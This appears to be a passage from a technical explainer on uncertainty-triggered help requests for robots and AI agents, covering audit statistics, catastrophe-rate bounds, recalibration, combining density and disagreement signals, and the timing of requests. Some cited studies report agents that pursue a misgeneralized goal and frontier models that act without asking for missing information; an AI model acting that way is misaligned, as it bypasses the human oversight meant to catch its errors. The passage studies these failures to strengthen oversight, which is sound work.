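The audits must also be independent. If a robot's runs last 50 steps, 299 consecutive steps come from about six runs and may provide little more information than six independent observations. Auditing one randomly chosen step from each of 299 runs avoids this, but the result is then an error rate averaged over runs.

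Like a conformal limit, an audited average can hide a group on which the agent is always wrong. A third mushroom species that makes up half a percent of the accepted photographs has a 22 percent chance of never appearing in 299 audits. The designer can audit unusual groups more often and weight the results to correct for the extra sampling.

If audits never find an error, the mentor may not be looking carefully. Including a few inputs with known answers, without identifying them to the mentor, tests this.

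### When the error is a catastrophe

At a rate of one catastrophe in a million actions, an agent that takes 10,000 actions a day causes one every 100 days on average. The table shows that ordinary audits could not confirm even this rate. Conditions would change long before the 86 years were over. A simulator can supply millions of runs, but then the claim depends on simulated ice breaking like real ice.

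Splitting the risk into stages does not avoid the need for a large amount of data. Suppose ice always creaks before it breaks. If fewer than 1 in 1,000 actions cause a creak, and fewer than 1 in 1,000 creaks lead to a break, then fewer than one in a million actions break the ice. About 3,000 actions without a creak support the first figure. The second requires about 3,000 creaks without a break, which take about three million actions to collect at one creak per 1,000 actions.

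So we have to rely on assumptions where the data is insufficient. If thicker ice is never more dangerous and 30 cm is known to be safe, then every greater thickness is safe too. Local generalization is less helpful here. With $L=0.01$ per centimetre, keeping the extra risk from an error below one in a million requires an earlier answer for a thickness within a thousandth of a millimetre of the current one.

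A designer should state the audited error rate and the assumption about catastrophes separately, because they have different support. A single observation can still refute the assumption, such as a stretch of thick, half-melted ice breaking where thinner ice held.

### Recalibrating when the audits drift

A clean audit is weak evidence about the error rate months later, so the designer has to keep auditing and choose how many errors in a batch will trigger recalibration. Suppose the limit on the error rate is 1 percent, each batch has 100 audits, and four errors trigger an alarm. The probability of an alarm in a given batch is 1.8 percent if the true rate is still 1 percent, and 74 percent if it has risen to 5 percent. Over 50 batches at a true rate of 1 percent, however, the probability of at least one false alarm is 60 percent. A sensible response to the first alarm is to audit more and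 ask for help more often until the cause is clear.

The rule also has to be recalibrated whenever the system learns from the mentor's answers. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) recalibrate their robot after it learns from human corrections, because the corrections change the movements it proposes. The count of clean audits then restarts at zero, since the earlier audits tested a different rule. If error rates stay high after several recalibrations, the problem is probably in the features or the score, not the threshold.

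### Adding a second signal

Density cannot detect cases where data are plentiful but don't settle the answer. Disagreement among several models can detect these cases, but it stays low where all the models have learned the same mistake. Combining the two signals makes sense when they miss different errors, which the designer can check by counting the labelled errors that both miss.

Suppose the agent would be wrong on 500 of 10,000 inputs. The density signal misses 30 percent of these errors and the disagreement signal misses 40 percent. Each also fires on 5 percent of the inputs the agent would get right. If the two signals are independent, the results are as follows.

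| Rule | Errors missed | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Density alone | 150 | 825 |
| Disagreement alone | 200 | 775 |
| Ask if either fires | 60 | 1,366 |
| Ask only if both fire | 290 | 234 |

Real signals are rarely independent. Without the independence assumption, a rule that asks for help when either signal fires misses between 0 and 150 errors and makes between 825 and 1,450 queries. In the worst case, it misses the same errors as the density signal alone, so the extra queries catch no additional errors. To keep unnecessary queries within 5 percent of the correct inputs, the designer can calibrate each signal to fire on at most 2.5 percent of them. The designer should then compare the pair with the better single signal calibrated to the full 5 percent.

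Robot learning has used the "either" rule for years. *Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift* (2026) describes EnsembleDAgger, a 2019 method in which the learner loses control if its action is too far from the expert's or if a group of policies disagrees.

Seligmann and colleagues tested the rule with two signals. The first is a density score. The second relies on how their robots plan: they plan a series of movements, carry out the first part and then plan again. It measures how far the new plan departs from the part of the old one not yet carried out. They calibrated each signal to a 5 percent false-alarm rate. The table gives four of their results, with two networks, π0.5 and X-VLA.

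| Task and network | Failures density caught | Failures inconsistency caught | Failures either caught | Successful runs flagged by either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack T, π0.5 | 53% | 35% | 66% | 0% |
| Drawer, X-VLA | 96% | 40% | 96% | 7% |
| Blocks, π0.5 | 3% | 82% | 82% | 14% |
| Drawer, π0.5 | 61% | 50% | 69% | 33% |

On two of these tasks, the pair did no better than one of its signals alone. On the last, the pair caught eight percentage points more failures than density alone, but false alarms rose from 12 to 33 percent. Density generally raised the alarm earlier, but less accurately. Both signals can miss a robot that confidently stops or ignores its instructions, and Seligmann and colleagues offer no formal guarantee.

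Römer and colleagues prefer to raise an alarm only when two signals both exceed their thresholds. The first is a novelty score, which measures how badly one network predicts the outputs of another on the robot's camera features. The second is the entropy of the robot's possible movements. With thresholds that vary over the run, requiring both signals caught 91 percent of failures and raised false alarms on 35 percent of successful runs. Requiring only one caught every failure but raised false alarms on 95 percent of successful runs.

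Their theorem limits false alarms on familiar successful runs but does not limit missed failures. It also does not apply to these varying thresholds. It does apply to a constant threshold, but with one, requiring both signals caught only 59 percent of failures.

Disagreement within a group of policies can be a poor second signal when there are many good ways to act. The policies may propose different grasps of a cup, all of which would work. On a cup-moving task, Yuan and colleagues found that EnsembleDAgger needed human intervention for 16 percent of the robot's steps, compared with 6 percent for their own method. On a block-insertion task, the figures were 26 and 5 percent.

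The method builds on KnowNo. It predicts the outcomes of ten possible movements, describes them in words, and forms a conformal set that can include "none of the above". The robot acts if the set contains one acceptable outcome, asks a question if it contains several, and requests a physical correction if it contains only "none of the above". The comparison counts a question as a single step of intervention, which favours a method that asks questions. The evaluation also has only 40 test cases, so an observed success rate of 85 percent is compatible with a true rate from about 70 to 94 percent.

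### Whether requests come before the error

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that help is most valuable before an irreversible step. Waiting may provide evidence about whether the agent needs help, but the agent may take that step in the meantime. KnowNo is designed to ask before it moves, which demands considerable attention from the people helping it. When it sorted toy food with a target of 75 percent, it completed 74 percent of tasks, compared with 38 percent without help, but it asked for help in 58 percent of steps and 92 percent of trials.

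A signal computed at every step can still fire too late. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) studied an agent that had learned the wrong goal in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. The agent trained on levels of the video game CoinRun with the coin at the far right, and learned to run right. It ignored the coin in test levels where the coin was elsewhere. Its mentor was a second agent trained on the test levels.

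Trinh and colleagues tried five signals based on the agent's action probabilities, each on 1,000 levels. All five did better than no help, with no significant difference between them. But the agent rarely asked for help at the coin, and made most of its requests at the far right wall, after it had passed the coin.

Asking at random moments beat all five signals. It did about as well as Deep SVDD, a novelty score that measures distance from the centre of the training data in a space learned by a separate network. Random asking has the advantage of starting early. A rule that asks on 5 percent of steps has a 92 percent chance of asking at least once in the first 50, whereas a signal that fires only at the wall triggers no request until the agent gets there.

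Trinh and colleagues trained two rules directly on the test levels to see how much better a rule could be. The rule that used the game's image asked for help on 11.4 percent of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The rule that used the agent's internal features asked on 6.1 percent of steps with the coin and 13.4 percent without it, typically near ledges. Trinh and colleagues suspect that these features do not represent the coin, since the agent could reach it during training just by running right. If so, no density score on those features could have detected a misplaced coin.

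Danesh and colleagues found a similar pattern in a larger study, which compared 23 methods in 19 environments and trained more than 2,600 rules. No method came first in more than three environments, and asking at random, at a rate tuned in rehearsal, beat more sophisticated methods in several. Signals based on the agent's action scores significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 environments. Among rules trained with access to the test conditions, those that used raw observations did better in 15 environments than those limited to the agent's internal features or outputs. These results are a reason to be wary of novelty scores on learned features, but neither study tested a Gaussian density like DDU's.

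Language-model agents have given somewhat better results. Piatrashyn and colleagues computed perplexity, a measure of how improbable a model's words are under its own predictions, on each proposed action before the agent carried it out. On household tasks in a text-based simulator, the small model succeeded 68 percent of the time alone. When about 15 percent of steps went to GPT-5.2, it succeeded 81 percent of the time if perplexity determined the steps and 77 percent if they were chosen at random. Random asking therefore produced about 70 percent of the gain, and the remaining difference is not much larger than the measurement error. Perplexity predicted errors less well when computed on the model's reasoning (AUROC 0.616) than on its proposed actions (0.684).

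Many agents do not ask at all. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) withholds information that an agent needs and tests whether the agent asks for it. Frontier models passed 75 to 89 percent of tasks when they had complete information, but only 4 to 24 percent when they had to decide whether to ask. A 32-billion-parameter model asked better questions and completed more tasks after training that rewarded it for asking when necessary and not otherwise.

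Detecting that a run will fail is also different from finding the step where help would save it. *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026) reports that thresholds on uncertainty also fire during successful runs, and that the signal that best detects failures is not the best guide to where to intervene. Its method estimates what an intervention would achieve at each step and limits how often interventions disturb successful runs. A designer with a simulator can similarly test a density trigger by replaying failed runs with the mentor's action inserted at different steps, then checking whether the trigger fires at the steps where that action prevents the failure.
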